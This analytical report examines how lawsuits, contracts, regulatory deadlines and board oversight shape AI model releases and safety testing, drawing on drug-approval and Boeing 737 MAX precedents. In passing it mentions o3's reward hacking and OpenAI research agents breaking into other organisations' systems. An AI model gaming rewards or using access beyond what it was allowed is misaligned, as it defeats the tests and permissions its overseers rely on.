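Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

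If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. If officials had had such a scale in June, they could at least have said which score justified the controls.

The companies that sell the models are writing the scale, however, and the published draft has no score at which a government should halt a release or let it resume. These thresholds could be simple. As with o3's reward hacking, 300 independent attempts without a success would be good evidence that a bypass works less than 1% of the time. A government could publish a condition like this, with a deadline for its own testers, and require written reasons for any extension.

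## Court orders: compelling, blocking and protecting a decision about release

Talks between companies and officials settled the June delays to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but other disputes about AI models have gone to court. A judge can affect a release by ordering someone to provide access, blocking the release, protecting a developer that refuses to supply a model on a customer's terms, or suspending a law that applies to developers. None of the AI cases below led to an order forcing a developer to release a model before finishing its safety tests. It is unconfirmed whether any other court has issued one.

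### Patients who wanted unfinished drugs

Medicine has a precedent on access before testing ends. The Abigail Alliance, a patients' group, sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. The group wanted terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left to have access to drugs that had passed only Phase I, which establishes whether a drug is safe enough for limited testing in people.

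A district court rejected the claim in 2004, and a divided appeals court panel accepted it in 2006. The full appeals court then rejected it by eight votes to two in August 2007, according to FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007). That decision, the D.C. Circuit's *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), stood because the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to the docket on Certpool.

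The outcome depended on how the judges described the right. American courts protect some rights that the Constitution does not mention, but only if they are deeply rooted in the country's history and tradition. The government needs a very strong reason to restrict such a right, but only a rational one for most other restrictions. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority considered a narrow right to experimental drugs not yet found to be safe, while the dissenters considered "a right to save one's life". A long tradition of letting people save their own lives is much easier to find than one of letting them take untested drugs.

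Because the majority found no fundamental right, it needed only a rational reason for the FDA's policy. Insure Reinsure reports that Judge Thomas Griffith found one in the need to protect patients, including dying ones, from drugs that might be unsafe. Judge Judith Rogers, joined in dissent by Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg, accused the majority of "a stunning misunderstanding of the stakes", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Rogers’ Abigail Alliance Dissent*. Her objection has force because a patient who will die before the tests end can't benefit from their results.

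The ruling makes a constitutional right to an unfinished AI model look unlikely. A dying patient has about as strong a reason to take a risk as anyone could, and bears most of that risk personally. Someone who wants a better coding assistant has a weaker reason, and other people are harmed if the model helps attackers.

The comparison is limited because the Alliance was challenging a government ban, while OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgement. The Constitution generally restricts governments, not private companies, and a victory for the Alliance would have lifted the ban without obliging any drug company to supply anything. A closer parallel would be a customer suing the government over the export controls on Fable 5. The ruling leaves Congress free to grant access by statute, and it does not affect customers with a contract. If a developer has promised a customer a model by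 a certain date, the customer could sue for breach, although courts usually award money in such cases and seldom order a company to deliver.

### Anthropic's refusal and the February deadline

A government can put more pressure on a developer than an ordinary customer can. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened Anthropic with two measures because the company would not accept new contract terms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

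American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

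In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave, including their "failure modes".

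The dispute was therefore about limits on use, not unfinished tests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers ran their own evaluations of each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and nobody proposed skipping them. Anthropic's test results mattered because they gave the company a reason to keep the limits. The case shows what can happen to a developer that refuses a powerful customer, but no court had to decide whether anyone can demand an untested model.

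At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president require companies to give defence orders priority. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, who was at the meeting, gave this account, and the government did not dispute it in court.

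Using the act this way would have come close to compelling a release. If the act allowed the government to demand a model without its contractual limits, officials might argue that it also allowed them to demand a model before its developer considered it ready. The government chose the supply-chain label instead, so the courts did not have to decide whether the act allowed either demand.

Lin pointed out that the two threats were also inconsistent. The label implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from, while the act would have treated it as essential to national security.

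President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Yet both men allowed the Pentagon up to six more months to phase Claude out, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his under secretary told Amodei in an email about the contract that they were "very close here".

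More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the label. The company said it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood.

### Two courts disagree about the label

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. A 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

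| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban and the label under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the label under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims, including those against the label under the 2010 law |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the label under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

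Lin granted the March injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. She wrote that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian" idea of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, as quoted in The Decoder's *Federal judge blocks Trump's ban on Anthropic AI models*. The injunction protected Anthropic from punishment for refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers.

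The D.C. Circuit was more reluctant to intervene. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It agreed, however, to hear the case quickly.

In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government had suggested that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon deployed it.

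A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the word "manipulate". In his view, Anthropic manipulated its product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, even if the company meant no harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it follows words such as "sabotage". Otherwise, she warned, the government could exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith.

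Refusal training is an ordinary safeguard, so the majority's reading might let the Pentagon exclude other developers because their models refuse certain requests. Exclusion would not oblige a developer to remove the safeguard or release anything, but it would make the safeguard more expensive to keep. A company as large as Anthropic can probably bear the cost, and the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. A small company that sells mainly to government contractors might have to remove the safeguard.

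The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin relied on the timing and on angry posts by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and public stance. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's safety advocacy for years and excluded the company only after it rejected the contract term. Both points are reasonable, and the refusal and the criticism came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. But a contract dispute alone does not easily explain a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

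On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The main rulings had taken 171 and 200 days. A rival could catch up with the disputed model in that time, so a developer or government that wants a court to change a release date usually needs a temporary order.

### Florida's request to stop OpenAI's development

Florida has asked for such an order. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. It alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers and misrepresented its safety (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

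OpenAI moved the case to a federal court, and in July the state asked the judge there to send it back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The case had evidently returned to state court by 28 September, when Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction.

The Florida attorney general's most far-reaching demand is that OpenAI stop developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Other demands would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop the company from calling it safe. WLRN's list does not specify who the third party would be, what it would test or how quickly it would have to decide.

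The demand also covers development, not just release. There is good reason to look at development, because the breaches Uthmeier cites happened before any release. Read literally, though, the order would stop OpenAI from training a safer replacement for a faulty model until the third party approved.

American courts generally weigh four factors before granting a temporary injunction: the applicant's chance of winning the case, whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm without the order, how much the order would harm others, and the public interest. Such orders are hard to get. According to a Vermont Judiciary document, a court considering a user's request to stop software updates, apparently to a chatbot, called an injunction "an extraordinary remedy".

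WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports Uthmeier's argument that the state faces an easier test because the trade practices law expressly allows injunctions. On his view, the state has to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, and does not have to prove irreparable harm or that other remedies, such as damages, would be inadequate. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion. Under the usual test it could argue that no harm was imminent, but the pause would matter much less under Uthmeier's test.

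Even then, he would have to connect the violation to the remedy. The lawsuit is about how OpenAI designed, marketed and sold ChatGPT to Floridians, but much of the evidence for halting development concerns agents that broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. These incidents may show that OpenAI could not control its research systems, but they are not direct evidence that it deceived ChatGPT's users. A judge could grant the demands about minors and advertising and still refuse to halt development.

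Uthmeier also uses Altman's words against him. Five days before the motion, Altman had agreed at the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion describes OpenAI and Altman as having "asked the government to tie them to the mast". This is effective rhetoric, but someone can ask for rules that bind every developer without agreeing to an order that binds only one.

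OpenAI made this distinction in its public answer. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the pause in training and said the company wanted state policies to apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is a fair point about competition but a weaker defence in court, because a judge can decide only the case against the companies the state has sued, which do not include OpenAI's rivals.

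FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that the decision is up to the judge, but whether the judge has ruled is unconfirmed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the order Florida requested was probably not in force by then.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cost of hurried tests

A lawsuit can also discourage an early release by making the developer pay for the harm it causes. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had confided in ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents allege that the company was negligent and cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could launch before Google's event. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. It is unconfirmed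 whether any court has ruled on the allegations.

To win a negligence claim, the parents would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. OpenAI has conceded that the timing of GPT-4o's tests was "squeezed", which may help the parents prove the first point.

Causation looks harder to prove. The tests OpenAI ran that week were for catastrophic risks, and spending more time on them would not necessarily have revealed how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. The parents would probably need to show that a careful company would have run a different test, found the fault and fixed it.

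The parents would also have to meet the usual standard of proof in civil cases, "more likely than not". In the detection model used earlier, testers who missed a flaw in the first week would have a 31% chance of finding it in the next three. The chance passes 50% after about five and a half extra weeks, or six and a half in total. So if the invented detection rate were right, the parents could win on this point only by showing that reasonable care required much more testing than the four weeks in the earlier example.

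They also claim that the product's design was defective, an argument that depends less on how long OpenAI tested it. A large award on any of these claims would raise the expected penalty in the inequality for waivers. It could therefore influence the next launch date even though the judge had not blocked a release.

### Colorado's suspended law

Developers can also go to court to avoid a legal duty. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that requires developers and users of AI tools to take steps against discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and other important matters. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. They argued that the law violated developers' freedom of speech by forcing them to build the state's views on diversity into their products.

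On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's coming request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the protection covers violations through the 14th day after that ruling. If the court ruled on 1 September, for example, Colorado could never penalise or investigate a violation from on or before 15 September, even if the state won.

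Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend deadlines in the case, because state legislators might replace or amend the law before it took effect. The order was therefore not a victory for xAI's free speech argument. There is good reason not to make companies comply with rules that may soon disappear. Developments in the case and the law since April are unconfirmed.

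A court could suspend a law that required safety tests before release, which Colorado's law does not. The effect would be harder to reverse than that of suspending Colorado's law, because a developer that published an untested model's weights during the suspension could not get them back, whereas a company could stop using a biased hiring tool. A judge could reduce the risk of untested releases by suspending the penalties for late paperwork while keeping the duty to finish the tests before release.

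## Drug reviews and the Boeing 737 MAX: what deadlines did to safety checks

The Raines' lawyers will have to argue about what longer testing of GPT-4o would have found, but frontier models are too few and too recent to provide statistics on hurried releases. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved drugs for decades and keeps records of what happened to them afterwards, so researchers can compare drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Aviation offers a well-documented case. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, congressional investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and their report disclosed a sales contract that made one particular safety finding expensive.

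### Target dates for drug reviews

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA faced no time limit when it reviewed a new drug. Its critics complained mainly about slow approvals, not rejections. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA aimed to finish its reviews by set dates. The target was six months for "priority" drugs, which improve substantially on existing treatments, and 12 months for other drugs. Congress cut the 12-month target to 10 months in 1997.

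The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The extra reviewers probably account for some of the drop.

No law requires the FDA to meet its review deadlines, but the agency had promised to meet them for nine drugs in ten. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain that missing them could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. Once a drug was late, it could no longer count towards the annual target, so reviewers had a much stronger reason to finish a standard drug in month 12 than in month 13.

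The approvals followed this pattern. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review if it had not already done so. For priority drugs under the new law, the estimated likelihood rose eightfold from the fourth month to the sixth, the month of the deadline, then dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

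The standard drugs provide better evidence that the deadline itself was responsible, because their deadline moved from 12 months to 10. After the change, approvals in the tenth month rose sharply compared with the same month under the old deadline. The estimated approval rate halved once the new deadline had passed, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A safety agency may hurry to protect its budget because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, the penalty for lateness is certain, quick and easy to measure, while the consequences of a bad decision are uncertain and may take years to appear. An AI company is in much the same position before a launch, because it can estimate the cost of a week's delay but not the cost of a flaw its testers haven't found.

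### The disputed link to safety problems

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA objected at once that it could not reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, said the differences between its data and the study's were not small.

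By July, Carpenter had acknowledged errors that the FDA had found, but he replied that the FDA's own records also contained errors, and he kept his conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected finding that 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of being flagged for severe safety problems. That is only about 13 drugs, so errors in a few records could change the rate substantially. If four of the 13 were data errors, the rate would fall to about 10%.

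In the 2012 study, which covered more years, Carpenter and colleagues looked at 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the year of submission, how many drugs already existed for the disease, and how many approvals the company already had.

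They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups. Readers can easily misread a ratio of 6.92 as "6.92 times as likely", so the last column converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming for illustration that 4% of the other drugs had the problem.

| What happened after approval | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | Statistically significant | Rate if 4% of other drugs had the problem |
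|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | Yes | 22% |
| New "black-box" warning, the label for severe risks | 3.27 | Yes | 12% |
| Company discontinued a dosage form, such as one strength of tablet | 1.54 | No | 6% |

Discontinued dosage forms were the weakest measure of safety. A company may stop making a tablet because few people buy it, and demand can fall because of a better competitor as well as doctors' worries.

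The two groups of drugs may have differed from the start. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, while a drug with worrying results may take them up to the deadline. In that case, the drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if nobody had rushed. This can't explain the whole difference, because the most difficult drugs should run past the deadline and end up in the comparison group. Carpenter and colleagues also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and say the results support their conclusion. That comparison is a good check on this explanation, although medicine and safety reporting also changed between the two periods.

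In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the 2012 study's data and said the study had left out obvious factors that could explain its result. After they corrected the data and included those factors, the link between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had already argued the FDA's side in 2008, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

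The finding that approvals bunch at the deadline still stands. Even Throckmorton, who criticised the first study, said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. Harm from the deadlines remains unproven. A statistically insignificant result does not show that there was no effect, particularly when events are as rare as drug withdrawals, but a finding that disappears when other researchers clean the data is a poor basis for policy. It would certainly be wrong to apply the 6.92 figure to AI models.

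Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits of faster decisions could outweigh any harm from the deadlines, since sick people were waiting for these drugs. They suspect the damage occurs at the end of a review, when the FDA and the company should be settling the label's warnings and the plan for managing risks. If so, the agency could protect that stage and still keep the target date. The FDA began to follow the target dates less strictly in March and April 2008, just as the first study came out.

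### A discount that depended on the regulator

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from its rival Airbus, whose new A320neo competed for the same customers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a clock in the conference room of the programme's senior managers that counted down the days to milestones such as the first flight. The programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, called it an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its judgements come from one party, but much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

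Boeing also wanted to spare its customers the cost of retraining pilots. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. According to the committee's account, quoted by AirInsight, Boeing would have to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model, the 737NG.

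A clause like this makes commercial sense. Simulator sessions cost money and take pilots off their normal work, and Boeing had more control than Southwest over how different the new aircraft would be. The clause rewarded Boeing for building an aircraft that pilots already knew how to fly. The $1 million per aircraft was also modest, at roughly 1% of the price. A month earlier, Lion Air had ordered 230 Boeing 737s for $22 billion, or about $96 million each.

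The discount depended on whether the FAA required simulator training, not on whether pilots needed it. Boeing could avoid giving the discount by making the training unnecessary or by keeping the FAA from noticing that it was necessary, and the second option might be much cheaper.

Suppose an airline orders 100 aircraft on these terms, so that a training requirement would cost the manufacturer at least $100 million. If telling the regulator about a new system raises the chance of that requirement from 10% to 40%, the expected cost of disclosure is at least $30 million (the order and the percentages are invented). The manufacturer would face this cost even though disclosure does not itself change how safe the aircraft is.

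### What Boeing told the FAA

The 737 MAX had a new system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS acted on a reading from one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people.

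In June 2013, about 18 months after the Southwest contract, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, they did so because presenting MCAS as something new might have "a greater certification and training impact". One person who agreed to the plan was an authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA had permitted to check the company's designs on its behalf. The House committee found no evidence that this employee told the FAA about the plan.

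In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it to the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to share the result.

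In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

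It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Southwest contract. The 2013 minutes refer to certification and training in general, so they don't show that anyone had the discount in mind. Boeing had a broader policy of avoiding simulator training, and that year its managers rejected an extra speed indicator partly because it might have jeopardized that policy. Boeing would probably have wanted to play down MCAS even without the contract, but the discount made it more expensive to change its mind.

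### Where the comparison with AI holds

An AI developer could easily sign a similar contract. A customer might pay less for a model if the developer's safety team restricts its hacking abilities, or be free to cancel if a government review delays delivery. Both clauses would look like ordinary buyer protection, but they would give the developer's sales staff a reason to hope that the tests find no problems. Outsiders seldom see such contracts, so they can't tell how common these terms are. A contract can also protect a release gate, as a later section explains.

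Boeing's decision to present MCAS as part of an older system is also a warning for anyone writing rules for AI models. If a developer has to run a full set of safety tests on a "new model" but only a few on an "update", it has a reason to call its next release an update. The rule would work better if the required tests depended on how much the model's abilities or training had changed, although someone would still have to check the developer's account of those changes.

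Ideally, that person should not work for the developer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees at least had a formal duty to the FAA, while most people who test an AI model before release owe no such duty to anyone outside the company.

### Where it fails

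The FDA can meet its target date by rejecting a drug, which sends the work back to the drug company. Dying patients who sued for access to unapproved drugs lost their case. By contrast, President Trump's June order gives government testers up to 30 days with an AI model but no power to block its release, so the developer can launch when the time runs out. An AI company that sets its own launch date can refuse to release a model, but it then loses the sales. FDA reviewers had no product to sell, though needing more time put their agency's fees at risk.

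Drug reviewers and aircraft inspectors also work with more settled methods than AI evaluators do. They can compare a result with an accepted figure, as with the Boeing pilot's 10-second response and the expected four seconds. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient under a standard that had no such figures. But accepted figures can be wrong, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The four-second assumption was settled, yet pilots facing a cockpit full of conflicting alarms did not behave as expected. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations, which the House committee took as evidence that the regulations needed fixing.

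A regulator's power to refuse approval also helps little if the regulator relies on the company for its information. The FAA had that power over the MAX and certified it in March 2017. Its managers had also overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour on other questions, including lightning protection on the 787. Before letting the MAX return to service after the crashes, the FAA measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure in a simulator. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests as well.

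## OpenAI's safety committee and its agreements with two attorneys general

The main argument for giving an internal committee a veto over releases is that people inside a company can find out things the company doesn't tell a regulator. OpenAI has had two such committees. It shared the first with Microsoft, which bypassed it. The second can halt a release, and two state attorneys general can go to court to protect that power.

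### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, builds products on OpenAI's models, so either company could release a model too early. They therefore set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain capability level, including GPT-4.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the safety board's prior approval. When the New York Times reported this in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesperson first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. The company then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later, which was too late to protect the users who had already been given the model.

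OpenAI's directors apparently did not know about the India test. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, one of them heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof, she found that the joint board had approved only one.

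Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She is not a neutral witness, since she voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost her seat when he returned days later. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or security had not caused it. That finding concerns the directors' motives and leaves open what Altman told them about the approvals.

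The India test is the best-supported part of this account because Microsoft confirmed it. The joint board's rule was a formal check on releases, but only the two companies could enforce it, and one of them had broken it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits. In 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review of more than a year, during which OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, then agreed not to object if OpenAI met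 certain conditions.

The most important condition concerns the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety work. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model is below the thresholds that would block its release. OpenAI therefore can't avoid the committee's authority by rewriting its safety framework. The company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

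In principle, this means OpenAI cannot release a model without the committee's consent. But the agreement sets no test that a model must pass to get that consent, so the committee can approve a risky model without breaking any stated rule. The agreement also defines the committee's powers partly by reference to an unpublished September 2024 decision by the nonprofit's board.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company. He can attend all the company's board meetings, though, and must receive everything its directors receive, including any additional safety information.

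On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits. For example, if delaying a model's release by a month would cost $500 million in sales, a director must ignore that loss and consider only whether releasing the model now serves the mission.

The rule does not automatically favour caution. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that a future with widely distributed power is safer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who believes this can vote for an early release in good faith, and an outsider would find it very hard to show that money was the real reason.

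The remaining terms help the attorneys general monitor OpenAI. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to the loss of its right to appoint the company's directors. California can hire experts to study such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

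| Term | Who can enforce it, and how | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The nonprofit, under its contract with the company or by removing the company's directors; either attorney general, in court | The nonprofit can propose a change but must first notify California, which could dispute it |
| The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair stays off the company's board | Either attorney general, in court | OpenAI, only with the attorneys general's agreement |
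| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The nonprofit, by removing directors; either attorney general, if the nonprofit fails in its duty | The company needs the nonprofit's written approval, and California could still object |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of major changes | California, which could ask a court to stop a change made without notice | OpenAI and California together |
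| OpenAI attends regular meetings and supplies timely information | California, by asking a court to order compliance | OpenAI and California together |

The California agreement sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and sets no fine for a breach, though a judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply. Bonta also made his consent conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him and reserved all his rights, so he might try to challenge the restructuring itself. That threat was strongest before the deal closed, and a court will be more reluctant to undo the restructuring with every new investor.

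Neither side can end the California agreement alone, which makes it much more durable than a safety framework. How well it protects the committee's powers is less clear. The committee "will continue to have" the power to halt a release, but the same paragraph requires only advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, with no minimum number of days. OpenAI could argue that it may narrow the power as long as it gives notice, and California could answer that narrowing it breaks the promise. Requiring written consent for such changes would have avoided this ambiguity.

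Enforcement by the nonprofit has a more practical weakness. Nine of its ten directors also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring. If the nonprofit sued the company for ignoring the committee, almost the same people would run both sides of the case.

### Who has standing to sue

Enforcement falls to the attorneys general because hardly anyone else has standing (the right to bring a case). Courts generally hear only people with a particular stake in a dispute, and an interest that everyone shares is seldom enough. OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are all of humanity, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents them. California's statute on charitable corporations allows suits over a breach of trust by directors, officers, and people with a contractual or property interest in the charity's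 assets. The attorney general can also authorise someone else to sue, and a worried ChatGPT user would need that permission.

Elon Musk had a much stronger claim than an ordinary user. He co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, and he sued in 2024, arguing that its leaders had broken a promise to run it as a charity. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied him a preliminary injunction against the restructuring. She was unsure whether his emails with the other founders had created a binding trust, so he had not shown that he was likely to win. She offered him an early trial because of the public interest in the question. OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing because he had donated through intermediaries, but she rejected that argument in January 2026.

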